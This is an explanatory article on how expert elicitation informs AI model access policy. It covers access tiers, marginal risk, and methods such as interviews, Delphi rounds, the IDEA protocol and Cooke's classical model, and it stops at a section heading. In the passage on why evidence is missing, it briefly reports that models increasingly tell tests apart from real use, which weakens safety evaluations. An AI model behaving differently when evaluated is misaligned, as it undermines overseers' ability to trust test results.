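# Expert elicitation and AI access policy: methods, limits and how consensus on access is formed

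## What is an access decision, and why are experts asked?

An access decision settles who may use an AI model, how deeply, and on what conditions. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break it down into which part of the model a developer shares (such as its answers, code or training data), what people may do with that part, and which people may do it. A developer can give different groups different access to the same model. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, give the example of a company that gives the model itself to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers retrain it through the company's servers, and offers everyone else a chat window.

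Developers long made these choices largely by themselves, but in June 2026 the US government intervened. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, then asked OpenAI to restrict a new one, which went only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Developers and governments often decide on access before anyone has measured what harm it would cause, and asking experts to estimate that harm is one way to fill the gap.

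### From internal use to downloadable weights

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the code that runs them. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who has it. Most differences between kinds of access follow from this.

Only the developer's staff can use a fully closed model. Managed access is one step more open and gives vetted users the model under conditions that depend on its risk. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws might go first to the firms that repair them. Public API access is more open still and lets anyone with an account send requests to the developer's servers (an API is the interface through which other programs do this; chat websites work in much the same way). Because the weights stay on those servers, the developer can log requests, block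 some, close accounts or swap in a safer version. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, within set limits. Open-weight models are the most open, because anyone can download, run and modify their weights. Some scales divide this range more finely, including one with seven levels.

Downloading a model lets users do things that an API does not. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. A researcher can study the model's internals or repeat an experiment on the same version years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues list these benefits in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), but they also point out that the same freedom lets users train the safeguards away. By default, the developer no longer sees what users do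 with the model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer also has no means of intervening once the model has been downloaded.

Someone who can download a model may not be able to afford the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Small models derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, however, run on a personal computer. Because of costs like these, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the misuse risk of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese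 developer Z.AI. They are probably right, though the barrier is lower than the purchase price suggests, because users can also rent the hardware.

### What a developer can take back

A developer can widen access to a model at any time, but can narrow it only while the weights are still on machines the developer controls. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. After publication, hosting sites can take the file down, but people can keep and share the copies they already have. Licence terms do little to stop someone who intends to break them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly forbade.

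How easily an access decision can be undone depends more on who holds the weights than on how many people use the model. Sending the weights to a hundred vetted laboratories is almost as hard to undo as publishing them, because a single leak could make them public. Kapoor and colleagues say Meta's release of its first LLaMA model, in March 2023, showed how hard it is to enforce limits on who holds a model's weights. By contrast, a developer can withdraw a hosted model and later restore it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown of two of its models on the day the order arrived, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government lifted its restrictions about three weeks later. Even so, withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything, because users keep what they have already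 learned or built.

Kembery and colleagues give reasons to think that starting closed and opening up later can do more harm than just delaying access. Tight restriction can concentrate power over AI in a few hands. It can also hold up safety research that needs deep access, perhaps during the years when models are still weak enough to study at low risk. These harms may be hard to reverse too. The asymmetry is a strong reason to be careful about releasing weights, but it doesn't decide every case.

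### Public, professional and evaluator access

People often ask whether a model should be "open or closed", which runs together at least three questions about different people and different dangers.

Public access means giving access to a very large number of strangers. The developer cannot know their intentions, so the decision depends on what the few with the worst intentions could do and what everyone else would gain.

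When access is limited to vetted professionals, such as security engineers or virologists, much of the difficulty lies in deciding who qualifies and how to check. Kembery and Reed found that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. This is still a problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* covers a US "trusted partner" programme that gives chosen companies the most advanced models before the public gets them.

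Evaluator access is the access that outside testers get, often before release, to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The testers are few and known by name, and the debate is mostly about how deep their access should be. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading the answers), grey-box access (a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words) and white-box access (the full internals, with the ability to fine-tune). Testers with shallower access are more likely to miss something dangerous. Time also matters, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls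 for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The main dangers of giving evaluators access are leaked trade secrets and stolen weights, which Charnock and colleagues think contracts and secure interfaces can probably contain.

One can therefore consistently hold that the public should get a filtered API and evaluators a version with the filters off, because otherwise the evaluators would be measuring the filters. Publishing the weights answers all three questions at once, since everybody gets white-box access to the model, though not to the developer's training data or internal test results. Kembery and colleagues observed in 2024 that research had concentrated on the public and neglected the other groups.

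### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with their chance without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow.

Suppose 200 people a year attempt some harmful task. With textbooks and web search alone, 2 in 100 succeed, or 4 people a year. An open-weight model already in circulation raises the rate to 4 in 100, or 8 people a year. A company is considering whether to publish a better model, which would raise the rate to 5 in 100, or 10 people a year. The new model's uplift over web search is 3 percentage points. The marginal risk of publishing it is 2 extra successes a year, because the other 8 would happen anyway.

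The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues, whose framework is built around marginal risk, compare open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as web search. Anthropic used similar reasoning against the June order, arguing that other public models could find the software flaws in question. This reasoning is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series of them. If every developer measures from the previous model, each step looks small even though the total in the example has gone from 4 to 10.

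The number of people who try may also change. If the new model made the task look easy enough to attract another 100 people, there would be 15 successes a year (5 per cent of 300), and the marginal risk would be 7 instead of 2. A study that measures only how much the model helps each participant would not count these extra attempts.

### Why the data are missing

For a real model, hardly anyone has the figures that the example assumes. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk in most cases. The difficulty remained two years later, when *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act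 early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

One difficulty is that catastrophes are rare. Özcan and colleagues warn against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but weak. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 20 per cent a year, there would be about a half chance of three years without one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The record so far also comes from less capable models.

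Experiments are limited because the most direct way to test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon would be to let them try, which nobody should do. Researchers instead use substitutes such as harmless laboratory tasks or exam questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. This result is useful for ranking models, and the comparison with other open models bears directly on marginal risk, but it does not measure how many more people would succeed in a laboratory.

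Tests sometimes cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Test results that show no danger have also become harder to trust, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Studies may also finish too late to help with the access decisions that prompted them. Kembery and colleagues set a horizon of 18 months or more for studies of how later improvements change what each kind of access allows. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds, an 18-month study of today's best closed model would finish after comparable weights were already on the internet.

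### What experts can estimate and what they can only value

Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining specialists' judgements on a question that data cannot yet answer. Unlike in ordinary consultation, the organisers decide beforehand whom to ask, how to word the question, and how to record and combine the answers. They may use interviews or working groups, ask for numerical probabilities, or run a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer an anonymous survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons.

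Systematic expert review is also used outside AI. The international risk-management standard IEC/ISO 31010 covers it alongside reviews of evidence, as Tse and colleagues note. AI policy now uses both more and less formal versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on forecasting research by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Charnock and colleagues, by comparison, sorted their levels of evaluator access partly on the basis of "expert discussions", which may well have produced a sensible scheme but are harder for an outsider to check or repeat.

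Experts can estimate the quantities in the example above: how many people would try, how many would succeed with and without the model, and how far vetting would lower either number. These estimates may be poor, but they answer factual questions, so later evidence could in principle show them to be wrong. Evidence could not settle in the same way whether 2 extra successes a year are acceptable in return for cheaper medical research. A virologist knows far more than a shopkeeper about the chance that a laboratory procedure fails, but has no special standing to decide how much danger the shopkeeper should accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the factual questions and recommends no specific policies.

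In practice, a single question often combines the two kinds. Answering "Is this model safe enough to publish?" requires both an estimate of probability and a tolerance for risk, so two experts who both put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 per cent can give opposite answers. Tse and colleagues argue that the test results which trigger extra precautions should be set more conservatively for open-weight models. Their argument rests partly on an estimate that misuse more often goes unchecked once the developer has lost control of the model. How much more conservative the triggers should be depends on how much misuse a society will tolerate, and Tse and colleagues note that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models do not yet exist. If a survey asks experts only for the verdict, its organisers cannot tell whether the experts disagree about the probability of harm or about how much risk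 is acceptable.

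## How do interviews, working groups and Delphi rounds collect judgement?

In interviews, working groups and Delphi studies, organisers first choose the experts and the questions. The methods differ mainly in who hears each expert's views. In an interview, the expert talks only to the researchers. Members of a working group talk to each other, usually to agree on a text. In a Delphi study, the experts read each other's answers and reasons without learning who wrote them.

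Suppose a government wants to know what experts think of the statement "weights should be withheld until an outside test is passed". The statement leaves open who would run the test and what would count as passing. How much of this ambiguity comes to light depends on whether the government uses interviews, a working group or Delphi rounds.

### Choosing people and wording questions

Organisers usually look for experts through publications, job titles and reputation, then ask the people they find to suggest others. Referrals are quick, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) recruited this way for *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a study of biological weapons, synthetic biology and AI. They searched Germany, Austria and Switzerland for biosecurity specialists with advanced degrees or long practical experience,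 contacted 25, and recruited 13. The study included no AI specialist, and Sabra and colleagues write that, in hindsight, one might have been an asset.

Inviting more kinds of people doesn't guarantee a mixed panel. For *Governing rapid technological change*, a study of European AI governance, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) emailed 203 people in universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Only 29, about one in seven, ever answered. Two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

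Experts' ratings of their own knowledge are a weak guide to whose answers deserve more weight. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967), a review of early experiments at the RAND Corporation, reported no significant correlation between self-ratings and individual accuracy, though subgroups of more confident people did slightly better than whole panels. A better check is to include some questions whose answers will soon be known. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes a study at Philips in Eindhoven in which about 50 doctors estimated how many male employees were off sick. When the company's records arrived three months later, 12 of the 16 estimates were within 10 per cent of the true figure and the rest within 30 per cent. The sample statement has no true answer, so it can't be checked this way, but organisers could check the factual estimates behind it.

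Wording also needs testing before the study starts. Ojanen and colleagues tested their questions at a round table in Brussels about six months before the first questionnaire. Respondents still found some ranking questions hard to answer because they thought several options were equally important. The team dropped ranking from the second round.

### Interviews

Most research interviews of this kind are semi-structured. The interviewer has a list of topics, but the order and follow-up questions depend on the answers. A fixed questionnaire would make the answers easier to compare, but experts could respond only to what the organisers had already thought of. In the biological weapons study, two interviewers interviewed each expert individually by video call. They kept the conversation as open as possible and did not send the questions ahead, so that experts would answer freely from what they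 already knew, which also kept them from looking up figures beforehand.

The researchers then transcribe the interviews and attach labels, called codes, to passages. Every remark about who should run a safety test, for example, might get the code "choice of tester". Reading all the passages under one code together shows where people agree and which points only one person raised. Sabra and colleagues coded by hand, with a second person checking, and produced 2,322 codes from 13 interviews, or nearly 180 per interview. A second coder catches mistakes and odd readings, though two colleagues may well overlook the same things.

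The textbook rule is to stop recruiting at saturation, the point at which new interviews no longer bring up new themes. A team might decide in advance to stop after three interviews in a row that add no new theme. In practice, the number of interviews often depends on who agrees to take part. Sabra and colleagues considered 8 to 20 people a suitable panel and interviewed the 13 who agreed. Saturation also comes quickly when interviewees have similar backgrounds. The study might have gained much more from a first AI specialist than from a fourteenth biosecurity specialist.

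Suppose a virologist and a security engineer both agree with the sample statement, and an interviewer asks each of them what the test would have to show. The virologist wants evidence that the model gives novices little help with dangerous laboratory work, and expects most current models to pass. The engineer wants proof that nobody can train the safeguards away, and thinks no open-weight model could pass, so for the engineer the statement amounts to a permanent ban. A one-question survey would have counted the two as agreeing. But the interviews can't show whether either would change their mind after hearing the other, because the two never meet.

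### Working groups

A working group writing a shared text usually starts from a draft by the chair or a small secretariat. Members comment in writing or at meetings, the drafters revise, and the cycle repeats until nobody objects strongly enough to refuse to sign. Any remaining disagreement may go into a footnote or a minority statement, or may be left out.

Many expert meetings are less structured than this. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, set up working groups on AI and biosecurity partly so that experts could share their projects and best practices. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, held a round table with the Future of Life Institute for academic, industry and government experts. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises the findings and policy options from that event. To write such a summary, the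 organisers have to judge which remarks count as key findings. Organisers may also take part in the discussion. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe biotechnology workshops at which the experts who planned them also spoke and moderated. This probably makes the discussion better informed, but it gives the same few people influence over both the questions and the answers.

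Murray Turoff, one of the editors of *The Delphi Method*, thought committees had stopped working well for policy questions. A committee with 20 or more members rarely has time for a full exchange of views. Large organisations tend to send junior staff, who must clear any new point with a supervisor, and members avoid saying things they might later have to defend. Turoff was writing about government offices in the 1970s, but an AI company's employee in a working group on open weights probably faces similar constraints.

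A hypothetical group of ten, including the virologist and the engineer, has to turn the sample statement into a recommendation. A developer of open models objects that "until" could mean forever. A civil servant points out that no agency has the authority to declare a pass. By the third draft, the sentence reads: "Developers should consider delaying the release of weights for highly capable models pending appropriate independent evaluation." All ten can sign it, and "appropriate" covers both the virologist's test and the engineer's. The discussion raised two practical problems that separate interviews might have missed, but neither appears in the published sentence.

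### The Delphi method at RAND

RAND, a California research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early Cold War. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's purpose as getting the most reliable consensus from a group of experts through a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback". In the experiment, experts estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of highest to lowest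 fell from 100 to about 2. Nobody could check whether the final range was right, and a group can converge on a wrong number.

In a typical Delphi exercise, as Dalkey describes it, each expert first answers a written question privately, such as what year a technology will arrive. The organisers, often called the monitor team, send back the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers), and ask everyone to reconsider. In later rounds, experts whose answers are still far from the median have to give reasons. The team circulates these reasons, then collects and circulates counter-arguments. The final report gives the median and the remaining spread.

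Each part of the Delphi procedure addresses a problem with meetings. Anonymity reduces the sway of dominant people and lets participants change their minds without losing face. Dalkey cites studies in which the member who talked most had a large influence on the group's opinion, but influence had no significant correlation with competence. Repeated rounds let people revise a hasty first guess after hearing a relevant fact. Controlled feedback cuts out repetition and digression, which Dalkey calls noise, but it also lets the monitor team decide what counts as noise. Summarising the group's answers with a median allows the study to finish without anyone having to give way to reach agreement.

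Early evidence on whether Delphi rounds work was mixed. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that answers usually drew closer together from round to round. But in one earlier RAND test, 23 people answered 20 almanac-style factual questions and then revised their answers after feedback, while a control group of 11 answered the same questions twice without feedback. The control group's second answers were just as accurate, and they converged about as much on all but two questions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from reconsidering the questions rather than from the feedback.

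In the summer of 1967, RAND compared questionnaires with structured face-to-face discussion by having two groups of five graduate students answer almanac questions. Dalkey's team expected discussion to do better because people can share more information in a room. The questionnaires did slightly better, though the difference was statistically significant on only one measure. The answers were also better after the second round than after the fourth, perhaps because the students were tired. The experiment is weak evidence for how specialists would judge AI policy, but it is a reason not to assume that more discussion or more rounds always help.

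Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that it might be useful only for exploring ideas informally. Exploring ideas this way can still be valuable. Dalkey thought one of the most valuable by-products of the bombing exercise was the outline of a model, drawn from the experts' reasoning, which others later worked out in detail.

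According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), organisers of Delphi studies often write the first-round questions themselves instead of letting the panel raise the issues, seldom repeat the questioning more than once or twice, and ask for a single number without written reasons. These shortcuts are especially common in laboratory tests of the method, so we may learn little from those tests about a full Delphi.

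### Turoff's policy Delphi

Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 for questions on which experts disagree about more than facts. He wrote that on a policy issue there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". This goes a little far for decisions about AI access, where some people do know more than others about the chance of harm. Turoff allowed for that by having specialists estimate the effects of each option. But he did not expect their estimates to settle which option was best. He assumed that decision-makers wanted to see the options and the evidence, and would then choose for themselves.

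The organisers of a policy Delphi recruit people who are likely to disagree and look for the strongest opposing views. They may design the study to make consensus unlikely. They often ask separately how desirable an option is and how likely it is to happen, since an expert may favour a rule that no government will adopt. The main result is a set of options with the arguments for and against each.

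Setting out the opposing positions and the reasons for them seems to suit most disputes over access better than seeking agreement. Experts who share an estimate of the risk can still disagree about whether to publish a model's weights, so a minister would learn little from their median opinion and much more from seeing where and why they disagree. The drawback is that the minister still has to decide. A list of options can also make a view with one supporter look as credible as a view with fifteen, unless the organisers publish the numbers too.

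In the first round of a Delphi with 20 experts, 9 might agree with the sample statement, 6 disagree and 5 stay neutral. Their comments might then show that they interpreted the statement differently. Some want an outside group to test the model and publish the results before release, whatever the results are. Others want a pass mark that the model has to reach.

For the second round, the monitor team splits the statement in two and circulates the comments without names. Sixteen experts agree that developers should withhold weights until an outside group has tested the model and published the results. Only 8 want to withhold them until the model reaches a set pass mark, with 9 against and 3 neutral. Because the question changed between rounds, the increase from 9 to 16 doesn't show that the feedback raised support.

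In the third round the wording stays the same, and the experts see the figures and the best arguments on each side. Support for testing rises to 17. Support for a pass mark falls to 7, with 11 against and 2 neutral, and most opponents now give the same reason, that nobody yet knows where to set the mark. These shifts are small, but they are real changes of mind because the experts answered the same questions twice. A consensus-seeking Delphi would probably report agreement on testing and include little about the pass mark. A policy Delphi would make the pass mark a main finding, because the remaining dispute is partly about evidence that somebody could collect.

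### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

The study by Ojanen and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first policy Delphi specifically on governing AI. Its first round ran for three weeks from mid-April 2024 and drew 22 responses to a questionnaire with 18 questions. In eight of the questions, respondents rated how likely and how desirable a development was on five-point scales, and every question had a space for reasons. The second round was shorter and dealt with specific policies. It drew 19 responses, 12 of them from first-round participants.

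The researchers departed from the usual Delphi method by letting new people join in the second round, because they wanted as wide a range of views as possible. Since the newcomers had no earlier answers to revise, the researchers told the panel only the general findings of the first round. These choices are defensible for a study of options, but they make the study closer to two linked surveys than to the procedure RAND designed, and it cannot show whether a good argument changed anyone's mind.

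The main finding was a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. About 86 per cent thought strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable or very desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely or very likely. In the second round, 84 per cent considered enforcement resources important for keeping EU rules up to date, while 61 per cent said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI. Four in five rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent in that round came from industry, so this figure is best read as the view of officials, academics and campaigners.

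One question close to the subject of access asked whether, in the next few years, safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on the development and deployment of ever larger models, "including open-source models". Of the panel, 48 per cent thought this desirable or very desirable, and 24 per cent thought it undesirable. Forty-six per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 41 per cent were neutral on its likelihood. Anyone who wanted to restrict downloadable weights but not hosted models could say so only in the comments, so we can't tell from the answers how much of the support was for restricting open weights. Ojanen and colleagues thought the panel's doubts had been borne out by late 2025. About six months later, the US government temporarily restricted two Anthropic models.

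Disagreement may also be the main result of an ordinary Delphi. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes an earlier study in which 59 experts differed widely on the risks of biological weapons.

### Thirteen experts on AI and biological weapons

Sabra and colleagues combined all three methods. They used the interviews from February 2024 to write a 23-question survey, which 12 of the 13 experts answered. Ten took part in two online workshops, where they discussed invented attack scenarios in April and the survey results and possible recommendations in August.

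After the first survey, the team removed the questions on which the panel already agreed. This saved time, but the experts could not revise those answers in the second survey. Most experts barely changed their answers to the remaining questions, even after seeing other people's reasons. The workshops were not anonymous. The organisers tried small mixed groups to limit the influence of dominant voices, but the experts objected and preferred to talk as one group.

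The panel ranked naturally occurring pathogens as the most worrying of the biological threats it considered, and the deliberate release of genetically modified ones as the least. Still, eight of the 12 experts thought synthetic agents might become more important than conventional biological weapons within ten years. The panel agreed that biosafety law was sufficient as of 2024 but that regulation would not keep pace with synthetic biology. It ranked AI protein-design tools, large language models and machine learning for predicting chemical reactions near the top of the technologies converging with synthetic biology. These are informed views about biosecurity but weaker evidence about what AI models can do.

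The recommendations should be read more cautiously than the survey answers. The experts sketched some ideas at the August workshop, and Sabra and colleagues later developed these and combined them with proposals from the literature. The final list ranges from staff training to binding international agreements on AI. A reader can't easily tell which items all ten workshop members supported, which came from one person, and which the researchers added afterwards.

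### Cost, speed and what the reader cannot see

Interviews take little of each expert's time but a lot of the researchers', mostly for transcription and coding. Working groups take less of the researchers' time but more of the experts', since ten people have to listen while one speaks. A Delphi, as Linstone and Turoff point out, moves much of the work of communication from the panel to the monitor team. That makes it easier to recruit busy people in different countries, but it can lead organisers to ask too much of them. Sabra and colleagues designed their survey to take 15 to 20 minutes, but the first version had 131 separate items to judge, which left seven to nine seconds for each.

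A working group can be the fastest of the three methods if its members are willing to meet at short notice and sign a document the same day. Each Delphi round usually takes weeks. For all three methods, writing up and publishing the results can take longer than asking the experts. The summary of the June 2025 round table appeared in January 2026, and the article on biological weapons came out some 20 months after the last workshop. An organiser who wants to influence an access decision would do better to send interim results directly to the decision-maker.

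Readers of an interview study see the quotations that the researchers picked and have to trust the coding. Readers of a working group's report see the final wording but rarely learn who made concessions or what they got in return. A Delphi report usually has more numbers, which can make it look more transparent than it is, because it seldom shows how the monitor team chose which arguments to pass on. Publishing every version of each question, with the answers to it, would solve part of this problem with very little extra work.

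Sabra and colleagues withheld the results of their scenario workshop because the details might help an attacker. That was probably the right decision, but outsiders cannot check the part of the study that dealt most directly with how an attack might work.

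## How are experts' probabilities elicited and combined?

Most of the panels described so far produced ratings, rankings or drafts. A government deciding on a model's release may need more than experts' description of the risk as "serious", because one expert may use that word for a chance of one in ten and another for one in ten thousand. Organisers can ask for probabilities instead, but they then have to deal with overconfident experts and decide how to combine several estimates into one.

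### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first investigates the questions alone and sends in private estimates. The organisers circulate everyone's answers under codenames, and a facilitator leads a discussion of why the answers differ. The experts then make second private estimates, which the organisers average.

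This method is close to a two-round Delphi study with a discussion between the rounds. The discussion is meant to expose different readings of the question and let people share evidence, not to produce agreement. Hemming and colleagues suggest at most 15 to 20 questions in a day and 10 to 20 participants, although studies have found little improvement beyond 6 to 12 participants.

For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest, which should be between 50 and 100 per cent. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. If an expert gives a confidence of 70 per cent on ten similar questions, the truth should fall inside the range on about seven of them.

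Experts choose different confidence levels, so the organisers rescale the ranges to a common level, usually 80 or 90 per cent. Suppose an expert's best guess for the number of ransomware attacks on a country's hospitals next year is 20, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60 per cent confidence. To get an 80 per cent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end moves from 10 to about 7 and the upper end from 40 to about 47. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident with this method than when they were all asked for the same confidence level, though asking for the same level would be simpler. The rescaling is crude, but experts can correct the result in the second round. For a one-off event, the protocol drops the fourth question, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

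In one of the guide's examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a single reef in the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the group mean was 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their estimates, including the expert who had given the outlier, and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Hemming and colleagues prefer discussing outliers to deleting them, because an unusual answer may rest on something the others don't know. Using the median would also have kept the first-round answer at 0.5 or below, without any discussion.

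IDEA studies usually average the experts' lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. This is easy to explain but can hide disagreement. If one expert's range is 1 to 3 and another's is 11 to 13, the averages give a group range of 6 to 8, which both experts consider implausible. The alternative is to fit a probability curve to each expert's answers and average the curves. In this example, the averaged curve would have one peak around 2 and another around 12. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that tests on data from 73 earlier elicitation studies favoured averaging the curves, but they kept the simpler method for the time being.

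### Cooke's classical model

An equal average gives every expert the same weight, however good or bad their judgement. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, offered an alternative in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his "classical model", the organisers add seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, and weight experts by how well they answer these questions.

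For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called quantiles, that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often events occur, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers will fall into the four intervals. With 20 seed questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers.

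To measure how far an expert departs from this pattern, the analyst calculates

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where p stands for the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and s for the observed ones. For a well-calibrated expert who answers N questions, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly through bad luck alone. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

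For example, the true answers to 20 questions might fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across a cautious expert's four intervals. The test statistic is then about 1.8 and the calibration score 0.62, which is quite compatible with good calibration. For a bolder expert, the counts might be 4, 6, 6 and 4, so 8 of the 20 true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only 2 should have. This gives a statistic of about 12.4 and a score of about 0.006.

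An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the span of all the experts' answers, adds a margin of 10 per cent at each end, and compares the expert's distribution with a flat one across the widened span. The formula is the same as before, except that the expert's probabilities (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) replace s, and the fraction of the span that each interval covers replaces p. If the widened span is 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one with quantiles of 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. An expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

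An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' curves. If the scores above are typical of the two experts, the products are 0.14 and 0.011. The cautious expert would get 93 per cent of the weight with no cutoff, and all of it with a cutoff of 0.05. Calibration usually determines the weights, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of 100 or more. Analysts often score the combined curve on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and pick the cutoff that gives it the best score.

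Performance weighting can look better than it is if the analyst sets the weights and judges the result on the same questions. Cross-validation is fairer because the analyst sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the combination on the rest. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on the product of calibration and information. But the equal-weighted combinations were better calibrated, and performance weights won because their distributions were about twice as informative. That trade-off is good for many engineering decisions. It is less obviously good for decisions about publishing an AI model's weights, because publication is irreversible and the priority is to avoid a surprise at the top of the range.

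### Why good seed questions are scarce in AI

A good seed question resembles the real one and has an answer that experts cannot look up. Organisers usually want at least ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why such questions are hard to find for catastrophic AI risks. A modeller can check flood predictions against flood records, but the AI catastrophes being modelled haven't happened, and the near misses are badly documented. Even in cybersecurity, where incidents are common, the standard databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part.

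Benchmark results make convenient seed questions because new ones appear constantly. But they mainly test knowledge of AI models, and an expert can predict a model's exam score well while knowing little about criminals. Uplift studies are much closer to what the experts are asked to estimate, but they are expensive and few. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hope to register predictions before such studies report. They also suggest checking estimates against the attack statistics that security companies collect, but acknowledge that this is difficult while both the models and the attacks keep changing.

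Very small probabilities are harder to check. If one expert gives each of 20 unrelated events a 0.1 per cent chance and another gives each a 1 per cent chance, the most likely result under both views is that none happens. Seed questions can expose overconfidence about ordinary quantities, but they can't show which expert's tiny probability is right.

### Pooling 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent

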